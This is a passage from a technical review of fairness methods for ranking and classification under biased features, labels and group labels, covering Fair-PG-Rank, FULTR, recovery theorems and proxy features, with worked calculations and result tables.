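In the first list, the minority gets 84% of the majority's exposure. That is too much under the printed rule, because the minority has only 71% of the majority's estimated merit, so the rule pushes the minority down. In the second list, the minority gets 60%, and the printed rule leaves it there. The rule that matches the measure leaves the first list alone and raises the minority to 71% in the second. This is an improvement, but still well below what the minority deserves.

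The matching rule could not have raised the true disparity in any list. It takes exposure only from the group with the higher estimated merit, and stops before that group has less exposure than the other. If that group truly has more merit, losing exposure lowers the disparity. If it has less, the disparity was zero throughout, because the group with more merit never had more than its share of exposure.

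The reported result fits the inequality as printed but not the measure in the main text. A two-sided rule, like the one in Singh and Joachims' 2018 paper, could also have produced it, since that rule would also push the minority down in some lists. The main text doesn't include the program, and the printed inequality could be a misprint. But if the code had used the rule that matches the measure, the disparity should have fallen or stayed the same.

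*Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019), which Joachims co-wrote, better supports the broader point that post-processing can't correct an error in the estimates it receives. It tests a different post-processing method on Microsoft web search data, with simulated clicks and pages grouped by a quality score. The regression underestimated one group's relevance by 14.05% and the other's by 0.09%, and post-processing failed to reduce the disparity. When the researchers supplied the true relevances instead, the disparity fell close to zero.

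In the same paper, post-processing worked on a dataset of loan applicants despite poor estimates. The regression underestimated both groups' merits, by 15.86% and 19.47%, but the disparity came close to zero. Proportional fairness depends on the ratio between the groups' merits, and similar errors in both groups leave that ratio almost unchanged.

### The German Credit test

Singh and Joachims tested group fairness on real data with German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, each labeled as creditworthy or not. They turned it into a ranking task by drawing lists of ten people, with about four non-creditworthy applicants for every creditworthy one. The groups were men and women, and the ranker was linear. The appendix gives the range of λ as 0 to 25, but a plot in the published paper is labeled 0 to 100.

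On real data, a larger λ lowered both the disparity and nDCG, which confirms that λ controls the tradeoff between accuracy and exposure. Five training runs gave similar results, so the noisy gradient estimates don't make training unreliable at this scale.

The German Credit experiment doesn't show that the ranker discounted a bad feature, because nobody knows whether the dataset contains one. The dataset has no true values to compare with the recorded ones, and Singh and Joachims don't report how the weights changed. More random orderings could have produced the whole improvement.

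The lists are also poorly suited to measuring group disparity, because the disparity counts as zero whenever one group has no creditworthy member in a list. If a third of creditworthy applicants are women, then in 56% of lists with two creditworthy people, both are of the same sex, and the disparity is zero however the ranker orders the list.

Any split of the applicants into men and women will also put some people in the wrong group. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data, an applicant's sex cannot be recovered from the original variable. That variable combines sex with marital status and uses the same code for single men and for women who are not single.

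The correction appeared on November 28, 2019, ten days before the conference at which Singh and Joachims presented their paper, so they could hardly have taken it into account. Later researchers had more time to do so, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) finds that many studies kept extracting sex from the variable for years after the corrected documentation came out.

### The "toy experiment" objection

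A NeurIPS reviewer of Singh and Joachims' paper called the synthetic test "too much of a toy experiment to take too seriously." Another wanted it repeated with larger sets of items. The meta-reviewer recommended accepting the paper but asked for better experiments, including comparisons with newer ranking methods, and suggested datasets from earlier work on fair ranking that might suit the method better.

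Singh and Joachims replied that they had chosen a synthetic dataset so they could plot what the ranker learned, as direct evidence that it discounts biased features. They considered this discounting the key difference from post-processing, in which the relevance model does not account for fairness.

The reply is reasonable, since only a dataset with known true values can show that a ranker discounted the right feature, and real data rarely have them. The small number of features is a more serious limitation. With two features, one of them sound and unrelated to group membership, the ranker can lower the disparity only by discounting x₂, becoming more random, or both. A ranker with a hundred features could instead adjust the weights of many sound features that differ between the groups. The test also covers only one kind of corruption, a value set to zero for every minority item. A constant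 understatement or extra random noise might give different results.

### Tests by other researchers

Bower, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021) appear to have come closest to a replication in *Individually Fair Ranking*. They generated the same kind of synthetic data, with 100 training queries and 100 test queries, and ran Singh and Joachims' code with λ = 25. They confirm that the resulting ranker was fair between groups but don't report its weights.

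The researchers were more interested in whether a ranker treats similar items alike. They matched each test list with the other test list most similar to it when x₂ was almost entirely ignored. They then drew ten orderings of each list and counted how often corresponding items landed in the same position. Fair-PG-Rank did worse on this test than a ranker trained with no penalty.

Bower and colleagues take this as evidence that fairness between groups doesn't guarantee fairness to individuals. Added randomness could also explain it. In a uniformly random ranking of ten items, an item keeps its position only 10% of the time, even though the ranking ignores x₂. A high λ makes orderings more random, so the test can't show whether Fair-PG-Rank still depended on x₂. Repeating the test with sorted lists would distinguish the two explanations.

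The ranker that Bower and colleagues trained with their own method, SenSTIR, learned to ignore x₂. SenSTIR penalizes the ranker when its scores differ a lot between sets of items that should count as similar. To define similarity, they first trained a model to predict an item's group from its features, then disregarded differences along the direction that best predicted the group. In the synthetic dataset, that direction is almost exactly x₂. With a strong enough penalty, the ranker's scores depended only on x₁, so a minority item and a majority item with nearly the same x₁ got nearly the same score.

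This is a clearer case of discounting than Singh and Joachims' own result, but the setup helped the method much more. SenSTIR discounts whatever predicts group membership, which here happens to be the corrupted feature. It would also discount an accurate feature that differs between groups. Fair-PG-Rank's penalty compares exposure with the relevance labels, so it uses at least some information about whether a difference between groups is deserved.

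On German Credit, Bower and colleagues grouped applicants by age, with a cutoff at 25, and averaged results over ten random splits of the data. At the same nDCG, SenSTIR usually had a lower exposure disparity than Fair-PG-Rank, even though Fair-PG-Rank trains on that measure. Removing the age-related directions from the data before training lowered the disparity only slightly.

Bower and colleagues also tried both methods on the Microsoft web search data, which has about 33,000 training queries, 20 pages per query and more than 130 features. As λ rose, Fair-PG-Rank's nDCG fell below that of a ranker with random weights, and its exposure disparity also got worse. A trade-off between accuracy and fairness can't explain this, because setting every weight to zero would have brought the disparity to zero. Training must have failed in some way. They could not get the original Fair-PG-Rank code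 to run on this dataset and wrote their own version, so the fault may lie in either the method or the new code.

*Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* had already found something similar. In its tests on Microsoft and German Credit data, raising λ in Fair-PG-Rank lowered accuracy and increased disparity. Two differences from the 2019 experiment probably contributed. Fair-PG-Rank learned from simulated clicks, which favor items already near the top, instead of correct labels. The researchers also measured disparity on average across queries, whereas Fair-PG-Rank tries to reduce it within each query. These results provide little evidence about how Fair-PG-Rank handles a corrupted feature when the labels are sound, but together with Bower and colleagues' results, they are a reason not to assume that it scales up easily.

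No one seems to have published a test that adds a known error to one feature of a large ranking dataset and then checks whether a fairness penalty leads the ranker to discount that feature. Such a test would not be difficult. A researcher could take a public web search dataset with expert labels, assign a random fifth of the pages to an artificial minority, and set one useful feature to zero for those pages. Because the original values are known, the researcher could compare the trained ranker with an equally random ranker and with one trained on the uncorrupted data. Repeating this with understated and noisy values, and with neural networks as well as linear models, would answer most of the reviewers' objections.

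## When the relevance labels are biased too

In Singh and Joachims' synthetic dataset, the minority's x₂ is wrong, but the relevance labels are correct for both groups. A penalty based on merit can therefore detect that the minority gets too little exposure. If the labels also understate the minority's merit, the penalty treats part of the shortfall in exposure as deserved.

### A gap that the penalty accepts

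Suppose both groups have an average true relevance of 3, but the judges labeled each minority item at 0.7 times its true relevance. The average label is then 3 for the majority and 2.1 for the minority. A rule that makes exposure proportional to merit therefore allows minority items 70% of the majority's exposure. In a list of eight majority and two minority items, the average exposure is then 0.34 for the minority and 0.48 for the majority, although both deserve 0.45.

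The disparity in this list is zero when calculated from the labels. It is 0.048 when calculated from the true merits with the minority as the group to protect, and would be 0.066 if both minority items were at the very bottom. A larger penalty weight doesn't help, because it multiplies the disparity calculated from the labels, which is zero.

The biased labels also make the corrupted feature look more useful. With correct labels, the pooled regression gave x₂ 0.625 times the weight of x₁. With the scaled labels, items whose x₂ is zero have lower labels on average, so the regression gives x₂ more relative weight. The weights become 0.94 for x₁ and 0.85 for x₂, a ratio of 0.90. A random minority item then outranks a random majority item 18% of the time, down from 25%. Sorting by these predictions gives the minority about 67% of the majority's exposure. The penalty's target is only 70%, so on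 average it has almost nothing left to correct.

Zehlike and colleagues point out that errors in the labels don't directly affect DELTR's equal-exposure penalty. But the accuracy part of the objective still rewards the ranker for copying the biased labels.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known real case of a biased label comes from US health care. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues described it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019). Health systems used a commercial algorithm to rank patients and offered those at the top extra help managing their care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health costs as a proxy for how much care the patient needed.

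The scores predicted costs accurately, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients with a given score were sicker. At the score that automatically qualified patients, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

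Several of the tests described earlier would have missed the problem if the auditors had used cost as the outcome. A comparison of near-ties, for instance, would have shown that Black and White patients with equal scores also had equal costs. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, make the same point about fairness constraints with a hypothetical hospital. If the hospital trains a model on cost and equalizes error rates across groups, the model will look fair even though the minority patients it selects can still be sicker than the others.

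Changing the label helped in the real case. Obermeyer's team worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to predict a combination of cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

### Learning from clicks

Many rankers learn from clicks instead of expert judgments. Clicks depend on an item's position, and they can also depend on its group if users who look at equally good items are less willing to click on those from one group. Correcting the clicks for position does not remove this group bias.

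*Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* presents FULTR (Fair Unbiased Learning-to-Rank), which corrects for position by dividing each click by the probability that a user looked at that position. Suppose two applicants are equally relevant, and over 1,000 searches the majority applicant always appears first and the minority applicant always appears fifth. Employers always look at the first position but look at the fifth only 20% of the time. When they look, they always click on the majority applicant but click on the minority applicant 70% of the time.

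The majority applicant gets 1,000 clicks and the minority applicant gets 140. FULTR counts each click in fifth position as five clicks, which raises the minority applicant's total to 700. This removes the effect of position, but the minority applicant's estimated merit is still 30% too low. More data would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

FULTR also replaces the ratio of exposure to merit with a product:

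merit of group 2 × exposure of group 1 − merit of group 1 × exposure of group 2

This is zero when exposure is proportional to merit. It avoids dividing by an estimate of merit, which would give the wrong disparity on average even if the merit estimate were right on average.

The method can also correct for mistaken clicks on irrelevant items. The operator places an item known to be irrelevant in the list and measures how often people click on it. In simulations where users clicked on 10% of the irrelevant items they looked at, the corrected version could bring the disparity to zero, while the uncorrected version could not, even with about three times as many clicks. But FULTR assumes that users mistakenly click on irrelevant items and overlook relevant ones at the same rates for both groups.

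Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, study what happens when that assumption fails. They use the term "group membership bias" for a difference in how users judge equally relevant items from different groups. In their model, each item in the affected group has

chance of attracting a user = β × chance of being relevant

where β is below 1, and it equals 1 for the other group. The model assumes that position bias has already been dealt with, so a method like FULTR's could come first.

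A team can measure position bias by showing the same item in two positions, but it usually can't measure β by showing the same applicant as a member of two groups. Vardasbi and colleagues estimate β by assuming that the true relevance scores have the same distribution in both groups. They divide the affected group's scores by various values of β and choose the value that makes the two distributions match best.

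Doing this separately for each query would force the groups to be equally relevant every time, which defeats the purpose of a merit-based rule. They therefore pool many queries that are likely to have a similar bias and estimate one β for all of them, so one group can still be more relevant to a particular query.

To test the correction, they added a known bias to several datasets. The table gives the results for β = 0.6 when a system ranks items directly by their estimated relevance. The fourth column shows how much exposure a merit-based rule would assign to the affected group relative to the other group. The correct value is 1.

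| Dataset | Groups | Estimated β | Assigned exposure, before and after correction | nDCG, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo (web search) | Artificial | 0.63 | 0.64, 0.94 | 0.885, 0.988 |
| Microsoft (web search) | Artificial | 0.65 | 0.63, 0.93 | 0.780, 0.966 |
| Indian engineering entrance exam | Sex | 0.55 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.970, 0.985 |
| MovieLens | Country of origin | 0.61 | 0.60, 0.96 | 0.998, 1.000 |
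| MovieLens | Box office | 0.58 | 0.60, 0.96 | 0.994, 1.000 |
| Academic search, 2019 | Authors' citation record | 0.63 | 0.77, 0.94 | 0.986, 0.999 |
| Academic search, 2020 | Authors' citation record | 0.61 | 0.63, 0.94 | 0.945, 0.995 |

In most rows, the assigned exposure before correction is close to β, just as labels scaled by 0.7 led to a target of 70%. The bias can greatly reduce fairness with little effect on nDCG. On MovieLens, the rule assigned 40% too little exposure while nDCG stayed above 0.99.

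Neural rankers trained on the biased labels also picked up the bias. On the Yahoo data, nDCG over the top ten results was 0.649 with the true labels, 0.580 with the biased ones and 0.645 after correction. On the Microsoft data, the figures were 0.320, 0.265 and 0.309. The correction recovered less of the loss there, possibly because the affected group was on average 2.2 times as relevant as the other, which breaks the assumption of equal distributions.

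The correction depends heavily on that assumption. On the entrance exam, the estimates of β were about 9% too low for both values tested, 0.8 and 0.6. That is what would happen if the affected group's recorded scores had been about 9% lower before the researchers added any bias. The method cannot distinguish such a difference from biased clicks, so it corrects for both. It failed to improve the ranking in 2 of the 32 versions of the two web search datasets. In those 2 versions, the affected group's true relevance averaged only 0.3 times the other group's.

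Pooling too few queries is also risky. On the Yahoo data, the estimates stabilized with about 10 queries when β was 0.8 and about 100 when it was 0.6. With fewer queries, the corrected rankings were worse than the biased ones.

All the bias in these tests was simulated. Vardasbi and colleagues cite user studies in which group membership affected people's judgments, but their own experiments don't show how large β is on any real site.

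### Recovering the best classifier from biased labels

Results are more encouraging for classification, where a model accepts or rejects each person instead of ranking them. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can sometimes cancel the bias in the training labels and produce the most accurate classifier possible.

The equal opportunity constraint requires the classifier to accept the same share of qualified people from each group. Suppose the minority makes up 20% of the population, and the best possible classifier classifies 80% of people in each group correctly. Someone then labels a random half of the qualified minority members as unqualified. Among the minority members that the best classifier would accept, 80% are qualified, but only 40% are labeled as qualified. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore reject the entire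 minority.

Under equal opportunity, a classifier that rejects every qualified minority member must also reject every qualified majority member. Accepting everyone the best classifier would accept contradicts 28% of their biased labels, while rejecting them all contradicts 72%. Training therefore keeps the best classifier, because the majority's correct labels outweigh the minority's wrong ones.

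This kind of mislabeling does not affect the constraint either. Because the errors are random, the qualified people who keep their correct labels are a fair sample of all the qualified people in their group, so the classifier accepts the same share of both.

When mislabeling is the only problem, Blum and Stangl's conditions reduce to

2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η

where r is the minority's share of the population, ν is the share of its qualified members who are mislabeled, and η is the best classifier's error rate. In the example, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.6. Their full theorem also allows for minority examples that are missing from the data. If the minority is at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, recovery works for any amount of either bias, short of losing all the positive labels or all of one kind of example.

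Equalized odds, which also requires equal acceptance rates for unqualified people, can't correct for mislabeling. When the best classifier accepts qualified people who were labeled unqualified, those acceptances look like errors, so the classifier appears to break the rule.

Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity, which requires accepting the same share of each group, also fails in their models, but this seems to be a mistake when mislabeling is the only bias. Changing labels doesn't change who is in the data, and they assume that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group, so that classifier still satisfies demographic parity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives exact conditions for demographic parity, which simplify to the same inequality as for equal opportunity when no examples are missing.

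Sharma and Deshpande also show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and they relax the assumption that the best classifier is equally reliable for everyone. Another theorem covers any data distribution and any type of classifier, as long as the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity and stays best after small changes to the data. If ε measures how large those changes can be and no examples are missing, recovery requires rν ≤ ε. With a 20% minority (r = 0.2) and ε = 0.05, up to a quarter of its qualified members could be mislabeled (ν = 0.25). They also derive limits on how many rounds of bias a system can recover from, which matters for systems that retrain on data they helped produce.

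These theorems assume unlimited data. Akpinar and colleagues tested recovery on finite synthetic datasets, using an equalized odds constraint to correct for missing minority examples. Even a fairly simple model needed a lot of training data. With smaller datasets and mild or moderate bias, the constraint did no better than ordinary training.

A more serious limitation here is that Blum and Stangl assume the best classifier is already fair, with the same error rate in both groups. A feature that is corrupted for one group usually makes errors more common in that group. In the earlier example of noisy scores, ranking by the best estimates put 22% of the noisy group's strongest members above the cut, compared with 100% of the other group's. Equal opportunity would rule out that ranking even with perfect labels. The recovery theorems therefore don't cover data in which both a feature and the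 labels are wrong for the same group.

### Fairness rules that survive errors in the data

A fairness rule can also still hold without producing the best classifier. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) examines which rules still hold when people are measured correctly, after a firm trains on faulty data. The firm gives each person a score and accepts everyone above a threshold, which can differ between groups. The paper compares demographic parity, equal opportunity and false-positive parity, which requires equal acceptance rates for unqualified people across groups.

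Their first proposition covers label errors in which past decision makers recognized only a fraction β of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group, regardless of score. Demographic parity and equal opportunity still hold, but false-positive parity doesn't. The constraint links the two groups' thresholds, so both rise and the firm accepts too few people from each group. The firm's payoff falls under demographic parity and equal opportunity, and may rise or fall under false-positive parity.

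The second proposition covers errors in the disadvantaged group's scores. It assumes that people at every score look less likely to be qualified in the data than they are. In general, none of the three rules still holds. Equal opportunity still holds if the scores of qualified people are correct and only those of unqualified people are wrong, and false-positive parity holds in the reverse case. Thresholds rise for both groups under some further conditions on the errors, but the disadvantaged group's threshold can also fall.

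Liao and Naghizadeh appear to have it backwards when they say that scores too low by a constant amount fit the second proposition. If the training data record everyone five points too low, people recorded at 60 are really at 65, so a score of 60 looks better than it is. The rules would still fail once the firm received correct scores, but the error would favor the disadvantaged group.

The second proposition also assumes that the scores are wrong only in the training data, but a corrupted feature in a ranker is usually wrong in use as well. If the labels are correct and the feature has the same error in both, a rule that holds in training should still hold for similar new people. The proposition is more relevant to a team that trains on old, faulty records and then starts collecting better ones.

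The experiments on real data cover only label errors. Liao and Naghizadeh treated the repayment rates recorded for FICO credit scores as correct, then lowered them for Black borrowers. Demographic parity and equal opportunity still held, but the violation of false-positive parity grew from less than 0.01 to about 0.04. Without a fairness rule, the lender would have rejected all Black applicants even at fairly low levels of bias.

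They also flipped labels in the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and in German Credit. The disadvantaged groups were women and people under 30. The table shows how fast the violation of each rule grew as they flipped more labels. A slope of 0.5 means flipping another 10% of the affected labels increased the violation by about 0.05.

| Rule | Adult: qualified women marked unqualified | Adult: unqualified men marked qualified | German: qualified people under 30 marked unqualified | German: unqualified people over 30 marked qualified |
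|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.007 | 0.001 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.019 | 0.544 | 0.068 | 0.007 |
| False-positive parity | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.187 | 0.003 |

Demographic parity was stable throughout, as the theory predicts. Equal opportunity was fairly stable when the label errors hurt the disadvantaged group but failed badly on Adult when the errors favored men. It should have failed on German Credit too, but that dataset had few unqualified people over 30 to mislabel, and the classifier already accepted most qualified people in both groups.

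Liao and Naghizadeh tested feature errors only on synthetic data. They lowered the average score of qualified people in the disadvantaged group and left the scores of unqualified people alone. False-positive parity still held, but demographic parity and equal opportunity did not. Equal opportunity was more sensitive than demographic parity to these errors, whereas it was more robust to label errors. A team therefore needs to know whether its errors are in the features or the labels before it chooses a fairness rule for robustness.

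### From classification to ranking

None of these theorems covers rankings, where there is no threshold and moving one item up moves another down, but some of the reasoning still applies. Equal exposure is the ranking counterpart of demographic parity. Neither uses labels, so label errors can't change what either requires.

The closest counterpart of equal opportunity would be to give relevant items from both groups the same average exposure. Suppose each group has ten relevant items, but the judges miss three of the minority's at random. The other seven are a random sample of the ten, so their average exposure is still a good estimate for all ten, and the rule still requires equal average exposure. A rule that makes a group's total exposure proportional to its total merit would instead allow the minority only 70% of the majority's total exposure, because it has seven items labeled relevant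 to the majority's ten.

This advantage disappears if the judges overlook a particular kind of minority item, such as people with unusual career paths. It also disappears if the labels are grades and the judges lower the grades of all minority items. A minority item with a true relevance of 3 and a label of 2.1 would then get the same exposure as a majority item whose true relevance is 2.1.

The recovery results are harder to transfer. Blum and Stangl's classifier can use a separate rule for each group, which a group-blind ranker can't do. Sharma and Deshpande's more general theorem allows a group-blind classifier, but only if the best one already satisfies equal opportunity, and a corrupted feature usually prevents that.

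### Whether to include group membership

Whether a ranker should receive group membership also depends on which part of the data is wrong. Zehlike and colleagues found that leaving out group membership was among the best choices in one experiment and among the worst in another.

Leaving out each person's sex worked best in a search for experts among 1,092 people who had written to the mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium. About 10.5% of them were women. For each topic, the researchers deliberately biased a training list of 200 people by placing male experts first, then female experts, male non-experts and female non-experts. The labels were therefore wrong, but the features were not. A ranker trained with each person's sex as a feature learned the bias and put all the women at the bottom, including the experts. Without that feature, the ranker put the most experts in the top ten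 and gave men and women almost equal exposure.

DELTR received each person's sex during training, but its penalty kept it from learning most of the bias. With a penalty weight of 200,000, it found more experts than the ordinary ranker that also received people's sex, and gave women more exposure. Reducing the disparity therefore improved accuracy, as expected when the labels are biased and the test counts true experts.

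Leaving out group membership worked badly when the ranker had to order engineering students by their expected first-year grades. The data covered five years, averaging 675 students a year, and about 35% of the students came from public high schools. The public-school students scored lower on the entrance test, but they earned higher university grades than private-school students with the same scores. The test therefore understated their ability, while the grades used as labels reflected it.

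A ranker given the type of school could correct for this, much as the employer in Phelps's model can add back a constant understatement. Without that information, the ranker was less accurate and gave public-school students less exposure. DELTR's penalty had no effect here, even with a weight of 5 million, because the ordinary ranker already gave public-school students more exposure than the others.

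In the remaining three experiments, leaving out group membership gave the protected group much more exposure than including it. The ranker without group membership was slightly less accurate for engineering students grouped by sex, marginally less accurate for law students grouped by sex, and more accurate for law students grouped by race. The ranker that used race put every Black law student at the bottom, including those with good grades and test scores.

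In the expert search, leaving out people's sex removed the bias completely because the remaining features apparently revealed little about sex. This is rarely true of real data.

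## When the ranker reaches parity through other features or group data are wrong

A fairness penalty lowers the weight on a corrupted feature only because doing so narrows the exposure gap. Any other change that narrows the gap also reduces the penalty, even if it leaves the weight on the corrupted feature unchanged. For example, the ranker can add randomness or, if it has many features, favor characteristics that are more common in the disadvantaged group.

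### Keeping the bad feature and adding a substitute

Suppose 80% of minority items and 20% of majority items in the synthetic dataset also carry a tag that has nothing to do with relevance. A ranker could keep equal weights on x₁ and x₂ and add 2.3 points to every tagged item. The table compares this with other ways of scoring the same items. The values are new calculations for lists sorted by score, again without the cap on relevance.

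| Scoring rule | Minority item outranks majority item | Majority pairs in the right order | Cross-group pairs in the right order | All pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 17% | 100% | 67% | 88% |
| x₂ ignored | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Equal weights, plus 2.3 for the tag | 50% | 87% | 73% | 82% |
| Equal weights, plus 1.5 for every minority item | 50% | 100% | 82% | 93% |

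Ignoring x₂ and rewarding the tag both bring the groups level, but rewarding the tag puts more pairs in the right order. The accuracy part of the objective therefore gives training a reason to prefer the tag and leave the corrupted feature alone. (The last rule is better still, but a group-blind ranker can't use it.)

Only the tagged minority items benefit from the correction. They now outrank a random majority item 59% of the time. The untagged items, a fifth of the minority, do so only 13% of the time, down from 17% before the correction.

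### Hair length as a hiring criterion

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, demonstrated the same effect with a simulated employer. They generated 2,000 job candidates, half men and half women, and used 70% of them for training. Past hiring depended only on work experience. A candidate's chance of being hired passed 50% at about 10 years and was close to 99% at 12. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so the employer had hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. (The formula printed in the paper gives the longer hair to the more experienced group, but the text and results describe it the other way round.)

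They then trained a classifier with an existing fairness method that uses sex during training but not afterwards. On the test candidates, women's hiring rate was about 105% of men's. The classifier achieved this by rewarding long hair. It rejected several women who had more than 12 years of experience but short hair, and accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them hired.

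Few employers would give a model hair length, but Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in real data. They used about 9,000 applications to a master's program in computer science, where men and women had almost equal admission rates, and added bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. A model predicting sex from the remaining features scored only 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even so, the fairness method moved 43 test applicants from admit to reject, and five of them were women whose other features were more typical of men.

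### Three results about group-blind models

The paper makes three theoretical points about methods that use group membership in training and then withhold it from the model.

If the other features reveal group membership completely, a flexible enough model can treat the groups as differently as a model that receives membership directly. In the synthetic dataset, for example, a neural network or a set of decision trees could learn to add 1.5 points whenever x₂ is zero, and so treat the groups differently without receiving membership as an input.

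If the features only partly reveal group membership, the model helps people who resemble typical members of the group and can hurt members who don't. This is usual for a ranker with dozens of features, each slightly more common in one group.

Third, a group-blind model gives up more accuracy than necessary. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for accept-or-reject decisions, setting a separate threshold for each group is the most accurate way to reach a given ratio of acceptance rates. On the admissions data, the fairness method could raise women's acceptance rate from 71.4% of men's to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and about 100% with accuracy less than one percentage point lower. The closest equivalent in a ranking is to add a constant to every minority score, as in the last row of the table. This leaves the order within each group unchanged.

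A better training algorithm would not solve the problem. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) derives the most accurate group-blind prediction whose distribution is the same in both groups. It depends on the best ordinary prediction and an estimate of how likely the person is to belong to each group. Two people with the same ordinary prediction can get different scores because one looks more like a member of the disadvantaged group. The optimal rule also generally doesn't preserve the original order of candidates.

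These proofs concern parity in classification and regression. A merit-based exposure penalty doesn't always require parity, but it creates the same incentive whenever the ranker underrates a group and some other feature correlates with group membership.

### A negative weight on the corrupted feature

The ranker can also overshoot on x₂ itself by giving it a negative weight, for example −0.25 times the weight on x₁. Minority items lose no points because their recorded x₂ is zero, but majority items lose points for a feature that makes them more relevant. A majority item with features (1.2, 2.4) has a relevance of 3.6 but scores 0.6, so it ranks below one with features (1.2, 0.4), which has a relevance of 1.6 and scores 1.1. Minority items outrank majority items 61% of the time, and the share of majority pairs in the right order falls to 67%.

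Whether a penalty encourages this depends on its direction. Even a ranker that ignores x₂ will put the minority lower in about half of all lists because of chance differences in x₁. A penalty that always protects the minority counts only those lists. Making the weight on x₂ slightly negative raises the minority's exposure in all of them, so with a large enough λ, training will push the weight below zero. Fixing the direction in advance has this drawback, though it otherwise suits a corrupted feature better.

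The measure Singh and Joachims use offers some protection, because it also penalizes giving the minority more than its share in lists where the minority has more merit. They don't report any negative weights. With a fixed direction, the simplest safeguard is to forbid negative weights on features that can only be evidence of an item's merit.

### How to spot a substitute

The shuffling test described earlier distinguishes these rankers. When x₂ is shuffled across all items and the lists are sorted again, a ranker that ignores x₂ still puts the minority item first 50% of the time. For the ranker that rewards the tag, the figure rises from 50% to 73%, because it still relies fully on x₂ and was using the tag to offset x₂'s effect on minority items. For the ranker with the negative weight, the figure drops from 61% to 50%. A large change in either direction means the ranker hasn't discounted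 the feature properly.

In a linear model, the team can also compare the weights with those of a ranker trained without the penalty. A substitute is a feature whose weight has grown even though it has little to do with relevance. For other models, the team can copy Lipton and colleagues' analysis of the admissions data. They trained a separate model to predict sex from the other features, then checked which applicants' admission decisions had changed. Applicants predicted to be female had mostly moved up and those predicted to be male had mostly moved down, whatever their actual sex.

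An outside auditor could use Ferrara's test when a ranking's scoring formula is secret. But the auditor has to leave suspected proxies, such as hair length, off the list of features the test accounts for, or the test will treat their influence as legitimate.

### What happens when the team removes the substitute

Deleting the tag or the hair-length column works in these small examples, but it can have side effects in models with many features and limited data. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies features that add no information about the target beyond what the other features already contain. Deleting even these features can reduce accuracy and affect some groups more than others.

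Their smallest example shows how deleting a spurious feature can make predictions worse. The target is 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature s equals z₁ + αz₂, where α is a number. The model is trained on one example, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and a target of 2. Many formulas fit this example, and training selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without s, that formula is 2z₁, which gives z₂ no weight. With s, it is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is 2, the model with s is exactly right, and deleting s makes predictions worse for any group whose members vary a lot on z₂. If α is −2, deleting s makes them better. The effect of deleting s on a group therefore depends on aspects of the data that the training examples don't cover.

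They found similar effects in larger models. One predicted from photographs whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature and 1,000 labeled examples.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
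| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The overall loss of one percentage point does not show that one group gained 26 points and another lost 11. In a model that detected toxic comments, removing identity words such as "gay" or "Chinese" led to an overall loss of 1.1 points. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 on harmless ones.

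Removing one spurious feature can also make a model depend more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair color from a lipstick model that used both hair color and earrings, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. The share of all photographs that the model classified correctly whether or not the earrings feature was switched also fell, from 68.5% to 66.7%. These changes are small, but in a ranker with twenty features that partly reveal group membership, each deletion could shift weight to the next feature.

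Khani and Liang's theory covers noiseless regressions with fewer training examples than features, and in one of their experiments the accuracy gap shrank as the training set grew. A ranker trained on millions of searches is probably less exposed to the problem than one trained on a few hundred expert-labeled queries. In either case, the team should retrain after each deletion, check accuracy for each group separately, and shuffle the values of the remaining suspect features to see whether the ranker now relies on them more.

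### Random errors in the group labels

So far, the team has known which items belong to the minority. Suppose instead that its records give the wrong group for a random 10% of items. Because the majority is four times as large, 31% of the items labeled as minority belong to the majority, while only 3% of those labeled as majority belong to the minority. With equal weights on x₁ and x₂, the true gap in average exposure is 0.17. With the faulty labels, the team would measure a gap of 0.11, about a third smaller.

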